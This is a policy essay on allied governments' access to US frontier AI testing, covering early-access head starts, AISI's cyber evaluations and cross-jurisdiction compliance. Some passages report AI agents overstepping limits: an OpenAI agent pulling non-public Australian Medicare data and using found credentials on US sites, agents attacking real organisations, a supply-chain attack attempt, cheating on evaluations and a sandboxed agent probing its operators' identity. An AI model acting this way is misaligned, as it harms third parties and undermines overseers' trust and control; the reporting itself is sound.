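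Publishing findings weakens the incentive to join. If CAISI published everything it learned about a model, an ally that had contributed no evaluators would read the same report on the same day as an ally that had contributed twenty. Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser described the same problem for military alliances in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966). An alliance that deters an attack protects every member, including those that spent little. A small country adds little to the total by spending more, and it benefits from the large countries' spending anyway, so it tends to leave most of the work to them. They found that in 1964, NATO members with larger economies tended to spend a larger share of their income on defence.

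Secrecy removes that temptation, since a government that stays out gets no value from findings only members can read. But it is a wasteful way to recruit. Sharing a report with another ally takes nothing from those who already have it, so unless the report would help attackers, withholding it leaves that ally worse protected and nobody better off. Secrecy also attracts members only if they actually get to read the secret findings, and no published American document promises allies that. Giving members the findings first and publishing them a few months later would probably be better. Governments would still gain something by joining, and outsiders would be harmed only by the delay.

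Britain does not fit a simple account of free riding. AISI is the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models, according to NDTV Profit, although the American economy is many times larger than Britain's. Olson and Zeckhauser allow for this, because a country will spend more when some of the benefit goes to it alone. AISI gives Britain a foothold in AI development and a political role distinct from the EU's, neither of which it could get by reading American reports.

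### Counting the days

The value of early access depends on how many days an ally gets and how long its repairs take. In the earlier example, a model reaches American agencies on 1 September, trusted partners on 1 October and the public on 15 November. Assume for now that attackers can use the model from the day of its public release, and that an outsider cannot start work before then.

American agencies have 75 days to make repairs before attackers get the model, an ally among the trusted partners has 45, and an outsider has none. If a full round of repairs takes 30 days, the partner finishes on 31 October, with two weeks to spare, and the outsider finishes on 15 December. If it takes 90 days, the partner doesn't finish until 30 December, 45 days after attackers get the model.

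| Time a full round of repairs takes | Days the partner is exposed | Days the outsider is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0 | 30 |
| 90 days | 45 | 90 |
| 360 days | 315 | 360 |

Being a partner shortens an ally's exposure by the length of the head start or the time its repairs take, whichever is shorter. With a 45-day head start, an ally that needs 30 days for repairs would gain nothing from a longer one. An ally that needs 90 days would still be exposed for 45 days, and finishing repairs a day faster would help it as much as getting the model a day earlier.

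Measuring a head start only by how much sooner the last repair is finished understates its value, because an ally fixes flaws one after another. Suppose an ally has 900 flaws to fix and fixes 10 a day. A partner with a 45-day head start has fixed 450 by the public release, and the other 450 stay open for an average of 22.5 more days, or about 10,000 days of exposure across all the flaws. An outsider still has all 900 open on release day, and they stay open for an average of 45 days, or about 40,000 days of exposure. A head start of half the repair time therefore removes three quarters of the exposure.

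In general, if *H* is the head start and *R* is a longer repair time, the partner is left with (1 − *H*/*R*)² of the outsider's exposure. For an ally that needs 360 days, the same 45-day head start removes less than a quarter of the exposure. Either ally would remove more by fixing its worst flaws first.

The assumption about attackers is rough, because they may have to wait longer if the public version's safeguards hold or the developer never releases the model. In either case, the partner's head start lasts until a rival developer catches up. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months.

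A government outside the regime need not wait until November, since it can look for the same flaws with the best model already on sale. But the November release may not help it much either, because attackers and defenders both look for flaws, and a safeguard that stops an attacker can easily stop a ministry's security team as well. Anthropic wrote in June that, to its knowledge, no developer had yet built safeguards robust enough to make such abilities generally available.

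### Project Glasswing and the wait for Mythos

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview for defence. About 50 organisations received it in early April 2026 to search their own software, and within two months they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. On 2 June Anthropic announced it was extending the project to about 150 more organisations, based in more than 15 countries, in fields such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Techzine counts NATO among the roughly 200 members.

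Many of the newcomers maintain software that other organisations and governments rely on. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing them makes sense in Buchanan's terms, because a member that repairs widely used software brings the club a benefit that may outweigh the added risk of a leak.

The model soon found more flaws than the partners could repair. Anthropic wrote that the bottleneck had become confirming, disclosing and patching them. An ally whose agencies take months to install a patch may find it easier to speed up installation than to negotiate earlier access to the next model.

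Foreign members' governments did not have to join American testing. Anthropic consulted the US government about the extension but set its own security requirements for entry. OpenAI also approached Europe directly. George Osborne, the former British chancellor who led its discussions with the European Commission, wrote to offer access to a new model and said the company had begun contacting member states, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

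ENISA's access took much longer to arrange. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that the agency would join Glasswing. According to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, the two sides were still negotiating the terms, including how much of EU systems Anthropic could see when European bodies used the model. Any government that uses a hosted model to repair its systems has this problem, because doing so may show a foreign company where those systems are weak.

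American export controls then cut off foreign access to the model in June. After Washington lifted them on 30 June, Axios reported that Anthropic and the administration were continuing with Glasswing, but Techzine says Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American organisations. ENISA began testing it only in September, and did not have access to the newer version, 5.1.

That was five months after Anthropic first announced Mythos and more than three months after it agreed in principle to let ENISA in, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached ENISA within about a week of its release. By then, the European Commission could enforce the EU's AI Act against the developers of such models, and it had said it would seek access if necessary. The Commission has not said whether that pressure led Anthropic to grant access.

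AI Frontiers described a two-month European delay, which is correct if measured to the date of the agreement. Measured to September, the delay was five months. If open-weight models follow the best closed ones by four to seven months, ENISA had at most two months, and possibly none, to prepare with Mythos before attackers could expect a similar model. In the meantime, the EU had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber for defence.

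### What the British pilots found

Britain offers better evidence on what a government can repair with these models. On 12 October 2026 its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that two government pilots had used frontier models to find over 1,000 possible weaknesses, according to NDTV Profit. Some of those will turn out to be harmless, and the figure does not show how many have been fixed.

*When AI Leaves the Lab*, a British government case study, describes one such pilot. Teams from across government met weekly and used frontier models to search code that their departments had already published. One team passed each collection of code through six AI agents in turn, each challenging the previous one's conclusions, and then had a person check every line.

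Over a month, nine organisations recorded 407 findings. Some were already harmless because other protections covered them, while others were new and critical. In one case, an outsider could run commands on a machine that handled a project's automated work by posting a specially structured comment on a proposed code change. That could have exposed the passwords and keys stored there. Departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407. The models cost £13,000 to run, or about £32 per finding, not counting staff time.

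This is good evidence for using strong models but rather weak evidence for getting them early. The case study doesn't indicate that the teams used unreleased models, and it concludes that many frontier and near-frontier models scan code about equally well if people set up the task properly. If so, an outsider could do much of the same work with models it can already buy, and in the example above it would not have to wait until 15 November.

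The conclusion may not hold for harder targets. Published code has already been through a good deal of scrutiny, and departments could show it to a model provider with little further review. The pilot's next phase will include closed code, which departments have more reason to worry about showing to a provider. More capable models would not remove the shortage of people either, because the agents produced possible flaws much faster than the teams could check them.

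### Would joining have brought Australia earlier notice?

A government may also hope to hear sooner when a model has attacked its systems. Australia had to wait almost three months for such news in 2026.

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending for an internal evaluation tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then retrieved public and non-public data from a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed these events from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI said the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and had created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

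OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, while reviewing past activity by the company's agents. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia's inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

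OpenAI took up to 54 days to learn what its agent had done, then waited at least 29 more before telling Australia. It attributed that wait to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. The Australian government had the information for the last nine days.

Taking part in American testing could hardly have shortened the 54 days, because evaluators who test a model do not see what the developer's agents do later. Metz, Stone and Bleiberg point out in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data* that developers themselves largely did not know of such incidents as they happened. The agent was also internal and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, so it may have been running before any government would have received that model for testing.

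The American government's experience suggests that regular contact with OpenAI would not gain a government the 29 days, though this benefit is more plausible because officials might hear of a problem informally. OpenAI's agents also behaved unexpectedly on several American government websites that summer. In one case an agent used login details it had found online to reach data from the Census Bureau, part of the Commerce Department. Hindustan Times reported in late September that OpenAI had notified the agencies only "in recent weeks" (*OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*).

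The Commerce Department also houses CAISI, which has had an agreement with OpenAI since 2024. The comparison is imperfect because the census data was already public and OpenAI said it was handling the most severe incidents first. Still, the department that runs the testing seems to have had no useful early warning about its own websites. High-level contact did not help Australia either. Its deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's Sam Altman about a week before the company formally notified the government, according to Head Topics.

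A standing contact with OpenAI might have saved most of the last nine days. Australia could arrange one without joining an evaluation regime, by giving developers an address that staff monitor around the clock. The minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, admitted that staff had checked the public inbox only once a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

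Evaluation and incident reporting are different duties. An evaluator examines what a model could do, at a time agreed with the developer. A developer's duty to report begins with an unplanned event and is owed to whoever was harmed. One agreement could contain both, but the American executive order does not require incident reporting.

The rapid review that Australia ordered after the breach also treated them separately. It listed prompt notice of incidents and independent assessment of models as two of six possible obligations for AI companies, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *Australia Moves to Tighten AI Oversight After OpenAI Security Incident* that in November the government backed all 18 of the review's recommendations, which include considering a fixed deadline for reports.

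How early an ally is warned depends heavily on when the notification deadline starts. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said in October that the company contacts an affected organisation immediately once it is confident it has identified an incident. He committed to no timetable and was waiting to see whether Singapore would set one, according to The Straits Times. Under that rule, most of the 29 days could recur, since OpenAI says it spent them checking what had happened. A deadline that ran from the first credible suspicion would bring earlier warnings and more false alarms. It would not shorten the 54 days unless developers also had to monitor their agents closely enough to notice a break-in. An ally can ask for that monitoring in its own law or in its own agreement with the company.

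## National testing capacity as the alternative

A government that wants such terms from a developer needs staff who can judge whether the developer is complying with them. An ally with good evaluators might not need to join American testing, but those evaluators might also be the reason Washington and the companies let it join.

### Testing, hosting and building

National testing capacity is the staff, computing, secure facilities and access rights that a government needs to evaluate models itself. Ministers often announce it alongside hosting, which means running models on computers inside the country, and building, which means training a model of the country's own.

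National evaluators, data centres and models each solve a different problem. Evaluators can find out whether an American model can break into hospital networks, but they can't keep the model running for the hospitals if Washington cuts off access. A national data centre can keep an open-weight model running, but not a closed model, because it has no copy of one. A country that trains its own model still doesn't know what a foreign model could do for an attacker.

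British spending gives some idea of what national testing capacity costs. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* breaks down a £2 billion AI plan from 2025, which gave £240 million to AISI and up to £500 million to a new unit that backs British AI companies. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* announced a further £120 million for AISI and £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies.

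| Capacity | British public money | What Britain still needs from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | £240 million in 2025, £120 million more in 2026 | Access to closed models |
| Hosting | An unstated share of the £2 billion plan, for a twentyfold expansion of public research computing | Chips, and most of the models to run on them |
| Building | Up to £500 million in 2025, £60 million more in 2026 | Chips |

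The money in the last row supports an AI industry, but little of it may go towards a frontier model. On 2 December 2026 the government awarded the first contracts from a related £180 million programme. According to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*, the winners were Arondite, which will help the Ministry of Defence run AI across its systems, and Doubleword, which works on making computing cheaper. A frontier model would cost far more than Britain is spending. Computer Weekly reports that Mike Dixon, a Liberal Democrat peer, told Parliament that the leading global companies were spending about £500 billion in 2026. The £560 million in the table is roughly a thousandth of that. In *Budget Bytes*, the trade association techUK welcomed the new sovereign AI money but called it modest by global standards.

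*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, mentions a plan for a "fully sovereign" British frontier model by a coalition of private firms including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK. It also lists national and regional models elsewhere, such as Latam-GPT in Latin America and SEA-LION in Southeast Asia. Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, so a national model can still depend on foreign developers. RUSI doubts that the push for sovereignty will produce real independence.

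The October package also relies partly on American companies. It includes £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic will give the laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, as much as twice the British contribution.

Testing is the cheapest of the three for a country that wants to work at the frontier. Britain's government testing agency is the best funded in the world, and it costs less than a large hospital.

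### What evaluators need

According to The Star, AISI had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, recruited from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. If its £240 million covers three or four years, it had £600,000 to £800,000 a year per employee before the October increase. Salaries are therefore probably the smaller part of its costs, which also include computing and grants to outside researchers.

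Much of the skill in testing is interpreting the scores. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the right answer by a shortcut has not demonstrated the ability evaluators meant to measure, so someone has to read through what it did.

The computing needed to test a closed model costs little, because the model runs on the developer's machines and the evaluator pays by the token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes. In AISI's hardest test, a typical run by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra used 73 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), so twelve runs would cost about $2,000. By contrast, AISI had spent five months building the simulated network for the test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test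 in five hours*. To test open-weight models, the evaluator must own or rent the chips, so testing overlaps with hosting.

Evaluators also need a secure environment for running tests. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people install. In an earlier experiment, AISI put an AI agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and the agent worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator. On 1 October AISI published an update on its security changes and said that work remained.

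An ally that set up an underfunded testing body would run the same risks and be less likely to notice them. A developer would also have good reason to ask about the body's security before giving it a model without safeguards.

Realistic tests depend on knowing how attackers behave. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the security design of AISI's hardest test, and the American company SpecterOps helped build it. AISI, the leading national testing body outside the United States, therefore still used some American expertise, but it bought this on the open market and needed no agreement with Washington.

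A smaller country can get much of the software free. AISI has published its testing framework, Inspect, since 2024, along with a large collection of ready-made evaluations, and in June 2026 it released parts of the research systems behind its own tests. The free software makes it much cheaper to start testing, but it doesn't meet the fifth requirement, a right of access to the models, which a country can't buy.

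### AISI's cyber tests in 2026

The April test of Claude Mythos Preview shows what a national body can learn once it has access. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of task. One is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, none of which any model had completed before April 2025.

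These exercises test skills in isolation, so AISI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker must chain many steps. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, and AISI later used it to compare open and closed models. AISI gave each model up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

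Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a second range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary office systems before it reached the machinery, so the failure is weak evidence about how well it would attack a power station.

A month later, AISI got different results with a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports these results and the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

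| Published | Model | Range | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

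A rise from 3 to 6 successes in ten attempts is weak evidence of improvement. If both versions had a 45% success rate, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more in about a quarter of such comparisons. The first success on Cooling Tower is better evidence. AISI concluded that a later version of the same model can change its estimate of what frontier models can do, so a government with access for only one test could have an outdated estimate within weeks.

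The older ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network.

AISI also estimates the length of the tasks, in human working time, that models can complete reliably. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. But only six tasks in the set took a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test could no longer measure the best models, even with a deliberately low token limit.

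AISI responded with Zero Energy, a better-defended range with no planted way in. A model starts without login credentials and has to gain control of a fictional company's research network. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would manage it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that one GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of an unrelated fault.

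The result comes with serious qualifications. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, and no security team was watching the network. AISI had also misconfigured a router, so the models could make their connections appear to come from inside the network. This let them skip a stage of the attack that AISI had meant to test. They still had to break into the hardened systems, but "12 of 12" overstates what they did from outside.

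For a finance ministry, the main lesson is probably that it would have to keep paying to update the tests. One test took five months of work, and the best models already pass it every time. If a government pays for a set of tests only once, those tests will soon be unable to tell new models apart.

Britain made practical use of the result. The NCSC told organisations to reassess their defences and treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date. An ally could have given the same advice after reading AISI's published report, but it could not have asked AISI to test the kind of network its own ministries use.

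### The withheld model

AISI depends on voluntary agreements with companies, which worked well until the summer of 2026. On 16 June, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with pre-release access to both Mythos and Fable, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

That access failed in September. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had bypassed AISI for the first time. In a letter that month, AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Bloomberg reported, in an article carried by NDTV Profit, that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation.

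A likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates American cyber policy. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official told Politico that the administration wanted to secure American systems before companies shared the models with partners. The official said the government made the request "because they're American companies" and that the policy applied to every new frontier model.

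The request put British testers behind American ones but did not forbid them from testing. Executive Order 14409 similarly lets the American government get a covered model up to 30 days before trusted partners do. But such a delay can have the same effect as a ban on pre-release testing if a company releases a model as soon as the Americans have finished. American organisations were already using Mythos 5.1 while AISI waited. The official's reason was unrelated to the quality of AISI's work, so better British tests would not have addressed it.

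The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its position, according to The Straits Times. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. In a speech the next day, he credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. When Bloomberg asked him how long the arrangement would last, he said a country reliant on someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but added that he was very confident AISI could test the latest models.

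Narayan also announced that AISI was testing Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new model. This announcement is weak evidence of a reversal, since the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The Zero Energy results are better evidence, because OpenAI had evidently given AISI versions of its newest models with the cyber safeguards turned off. Anthropic's position is less clear. AISI published an investigation of Mythos 5 in October, but its publications list for that month includes no test of Mythos 5.1. In December, AISI said only that it expected to test models from other laboratories.

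Within two weeks of the reversal, the Treasury announced the extra £120 million for AISI, and Narayan said that it was too risky for Britain to rely entirely on technology built overseas. The investment may well be worthwhile, but AISI's problem in September was lost access to a model, not a shortage of money, and more evaluators would not have restored that access.

### Access by law

The EU has given itself a legal right of access to general-purpose AI models. Under Article 91 of its AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to hand over documents and information. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model if those are insufficient to judge whether the developer is complying with the Act, or to investigate a serious risk across the EU. The office can appoint independent experts and demand access through the developer's usual interface or other technical means,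 including source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine.

RUSI contrasts the EU's powers with the American executive order. Both give a government a way to examine models, but the EU has published the legal basis for its powers, whereas the American order relies on a classified threshold. A legal right to examine models also applies to companies that would never volunteer, and it doesn't depend on a minister having a good relationship with the White House.

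The EU AI Act would probably not have given European regulators access to Mythos 5.1, because it covers foreign developers that put a model on the EU market and Anthropic had offered this one only to American organisations. A developer can keep its strongest model from European regulators by not offering it to European customers, but those customers then can't use it for defence either.

Enforcement gets harder still if Washington objects. Suppose the Commission demands access to a model on sale in Europe, and the US government, as it did in June 2026, forbids the developer to let foreign nationals use it. The company would have to disobey one of them, and it would almost certainly obey the US, which has jurisdiction over its headquarters, staff and most of its computers. The Commission could fine the company's European business or restrict sales of the model, but it could not send inspectors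 into a data centre in Virginia. Restricting sales would also hurt the European firms that use the model.

Even a cooperative developer may give a regulator less access than it would give a research partner. According to RUSI, laboratories are reluctant to grant the AI Office access because it is a regulator, and the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate access" without defining it. AISI helps companies fix the weaknesses they reveal, whereas a company that reveals a weakness to the AI Office may be supplying evidence against itself. Voluntary testing therefore has an advantage in depth of access, which matters a great deal when evaluators want a model with its safeguards off.

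Some British politicians still want firmer powers. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, pointed out in the House of Commons that AISI's pre-release analysis had not prevented xAI's model Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images, according to Westminster Brief. She asked whether Britain should review its voluntary approach. Her example concerns the power to act on findings, since AISI had no authority to delay Grok's release however well it tested the model. The AI Act allows the Commission to restrict or withdraw a model, so the Commission's evaluations can have consequences that AISI's can't.

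A legal right may be most useful as leverage, and it may have helped ENISA get Mythos 5. A government with a smaller market would have less leverage, because a developer could more easily stay out of that market.

### The network of government institutes

A country that cannot afford its own AISI can share the work with other countries. In November 2024, government testing bodies from ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that, like CAISI's, drops the word "safety".

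The network mostly works on testing methods. In July 2025 its members published a joint exercise in testing AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. The network met again before India's AI summit in February 2026, and in Seoul that summer, to work on best practice for evaluations. Shared methods help a small institute considerably, because two countries can't compare results if they gave a model different tools or amounts of computing power. But AISI's accounts of the meetings concern how to test, and agreeing on a method does not give members access to the models they would need to test.

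The United States was a founding member, but its closest cooperation with Britain takes place directly between the two institutes. In April 2024 they agreed to test models jointly, exchange staff and share access to models. Later that year they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The work continued under the Trump administration. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, covers the institutes' joint examination of a model that anyone could download. The White House request became public two months later, despite the 2024 promise to share access.

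In May 2026, AISI agreed with Australia's institute to collaborate on best practice and share research findings, and in June Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on working together on AI security. Australia and Germany could both learn a good deal from AISI without joining a US-led regime. However, AISI's knowledge of closed models comes partly from access that American companies grant, and a company may forbid it to share what it learns. If the companies withdrew that access, AISI's partners would also lose the benefit.

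### A substitute, or a ticket in?

National testing capacity is a very good substitute for joining the regime when models are open-weight, because any ally with a competent team and some rented chips could test them. It is a fairly good substitute for closed models already on sale, although their safeguards interfere with testing. It hardly works for unreleased models, where participation would be worth most to an ally. Even AISI lost access to one such model for weeks.

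The rival claim is that testing capacity makes a government worth admitting because it has something to contribute, as AISI does. According to The Star, AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and it shares them with the companies. Xander Davies, who works at AISI, said the companies then try to fix the problems and report back. Developers therefore have their own reason to keep AISI involved, regardless of the US government's position. CAISI also gets a partner whose results it can compare with its own.

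Britain's record fits this claim only in part. AISI's skill did not keep it in the queue in September, and published accounts attribute the reversal to lobbying and a royal summit. Britain also has an old intelligence partnership with the United States, so it is hard to tell how much of its access it owes to its evaluators. Singapore, which has its own institute but no such partnership, gets no priority access to Anthropic's unreleased models. ENISA, which has no testing programme like AISI's, got GPT-6 Astra quickly. Good evaluators seem to help a government that already has other means of getting access, and they are plainly necessary for joint testing.

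An ally can decide whether to spend the money without settling which claim is right. A small team using AISI's free tools could start with the open-weight models that its ministries run and that attackers can download. This work would be useful even if no American company gave the team early access to its models. The team could also specialise in something the larger institutes are less likely to cover, such as how models perform in the country's language or against the software its power grid uses. That would give Washington and the developers a reason to want its results, which a smaller copy of AISI would not.

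## Compliance costs across jurisdictions

If allies such as the EU, South Korea and Australia made their own tests compulsory, a company that had completed US testing would have to test the same model again in each jurisdiction. An ally that accepted US results would spare the company some of that work, and might hope for earlier launches in return. The benefit depends on how much work companies actually repeat, and so far they repeat more paperwork than testing.

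### Who pays

For developers, the main burden of repeated tests and reports is the time engineers and lawyers spend fitting the same findings to different forms. The American review already takes some preparation. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) advises developers to arrange security clearances, plan how to protect their intellectual property during the review, and allow for up to 30 days of government access in their release plans.

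Regulators pay for staff who can judge the quality of a test report. Levi and colleagues warn that customers may face delays. These delays are easy to overlook because they don't appear as an expense.

A manufacturer that sells connected products, such as home cameras, in both the EU and the United States may already have to prepare separate documents, deal with different assessment bodies and repeat similar tests, according to DIGITALEUROPE's *A practical path to EU-US cybersecurity mutual recognition* (2026). DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for the companies that pay these costs, gives no figure for them. Its stronger argument is that duplicate tests take scarce cybersecurity professionals away from security work. It cites a survey by the EU's cybersecurity agency in which 76% of respondents had trouble attracting such professionals. The shortage is probably worse in frontier AI, where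 companies and governments compete for the same few evaluators.

### What four laws require

The EU's AI Act, South Korea's AI Basic Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all put duties on developers of very large models. The EU's duties began in August 2025, although the Commission could not fine developers for breaching them until a year later. The Californian and South Korean laws took effect in January 2026, and New York's follows on 1 January 2027.

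All four use training compute to decide which models count. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and the others set their thresholds at 10²⁶. California and New York also reserve their heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Duty | EU | South Korea | California | New York | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess and reduce severe risks | Yes | Yes | Yes, under the developer's published plan | Yes, under the developer's published plan | Strong |
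| Test the model | Yes, including attempts to defeat its safeguards | No set test | No set test | No set test | Weak |
| Report on safety | To the Commission | To the science ministry | To the public | To the public | Same content, different readers |
| Report serious incidents | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | No fixed deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Same events in part, different deadlines |
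| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 30 million won, about $20,000 | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None |

The four laws overlap most on risk assessment. A developer that assesses whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon can use that work under all of them.

Jurisdictions require similar incident reports but set different deadlines. Suppose a developer establishes on 1 March that it lost control of an AI agent, which then injured a hospital patient. New York would require a report by 4 March and California by 16 March, while the European deadline would depend on the kind of harm. DIGITALEUROPE complains that companies already have this problem with ordinary cyber incidents, when legal and security teams have to run several reporting processes while dealing with the incident itself.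 A common form with a single deadline would remove most of that work with almost no loss of safety, and no government would have to trust another's tests.

None of the four laws requires every developer to submit its model for government testing before release. The EU comes closest because the Commission can evaluate a model itself, but the developer normally does the evaluation. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which developers can use to show compliance, also calls for outside evaluators in many cases. A developer can therefore run one good set of tests and report the results separately under each of the four laws.

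A developer with a turnover of $50 billion would risk a fine of up to $1.5 billion in the EU, 500 times New York's highest fine and about 75,000 times South Korea's. It would therefore gain far more from having American evaluation results accepted in the EU than in South Korea.

### Harmonised rules, equivalence and mutual recognition

Governments can cut duplicated work in three ways that people often confuse. They can harmonise their rules, so that each jurisdiction has the same ones. Under equivalence, one government judges another's different rules to be about as protective as its own and lets companies comply with the other's rules instead. Under mutual recognition, each government accepts tests or certificates from approved bodies in the other's territory, and their rules can stay different.

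Suppose the EU and the United States both want to know whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. If they harmonised, they would write one test with one pass mark. If the EU granted equivalence, a developer that met the American requirement would count as having met the European one. Under mutual recognition, an approved American laboratory could run the European test, and the Commission would accept its report.

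The 1998 mutual recognition agreement between the EU and the United States works this way for telecommunications equipment. American assessment bodies can certify a radio device against EU requirements without the United States having to adopt them. Even governments use the terms loosely, though. The European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025) uses "mutual recognition" for a plan in which the EU and the United States would accept each other's car standards, which is equivalence.

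Harmonised rules for frontier models look unlikely for now. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in September 2026 that the United States had publicly rejected international regulation out of concern for innovation, according to mitk.am's *ԵՄ-ն Թրամփին. Մենք կշարունակենք պնդել գլոբալ արհեստական ինտելեկտի անվտանգության կանոնների վրա* (2026). She said the EU would keep seeking an agreement and apply its own rules in the meantime. A week earlier, Finland and Norway had led a proposal, signed by 20 other countries, for an international AI safety body.

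California allows a limited form of equivalence, for incident reports only. SB 53 lets the state's emergency services office designate a federal law or guidance document whose incident reporting rules are at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then follow the federal rules instead. The office can do this only if there is a federal text to compare with the state's rules.

### What recognition would save

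Suppose *n* jurisdictions each require a test that costs *t*. Without recognition, the total cost is *nt*. With recognition, one jurisdiction tests the model and the other *n* − 1 check the report, at a cost of *r* each. The total falls to *t* + (*n* − 1)*r*, so recognition saves

(*n* − 1)(*t* − *r*).

If six jurisdictions each required their own $3 million test, testing one model would cost $18 million. If one jurisdiction ran the test and the other five each ran only a $500,000 check, the total would be $5.5 million, a saving of $12.5 million per model. These numbers are illustrative, and the saving would be much smaller under today's laws because governments mostly do not require separate tests.

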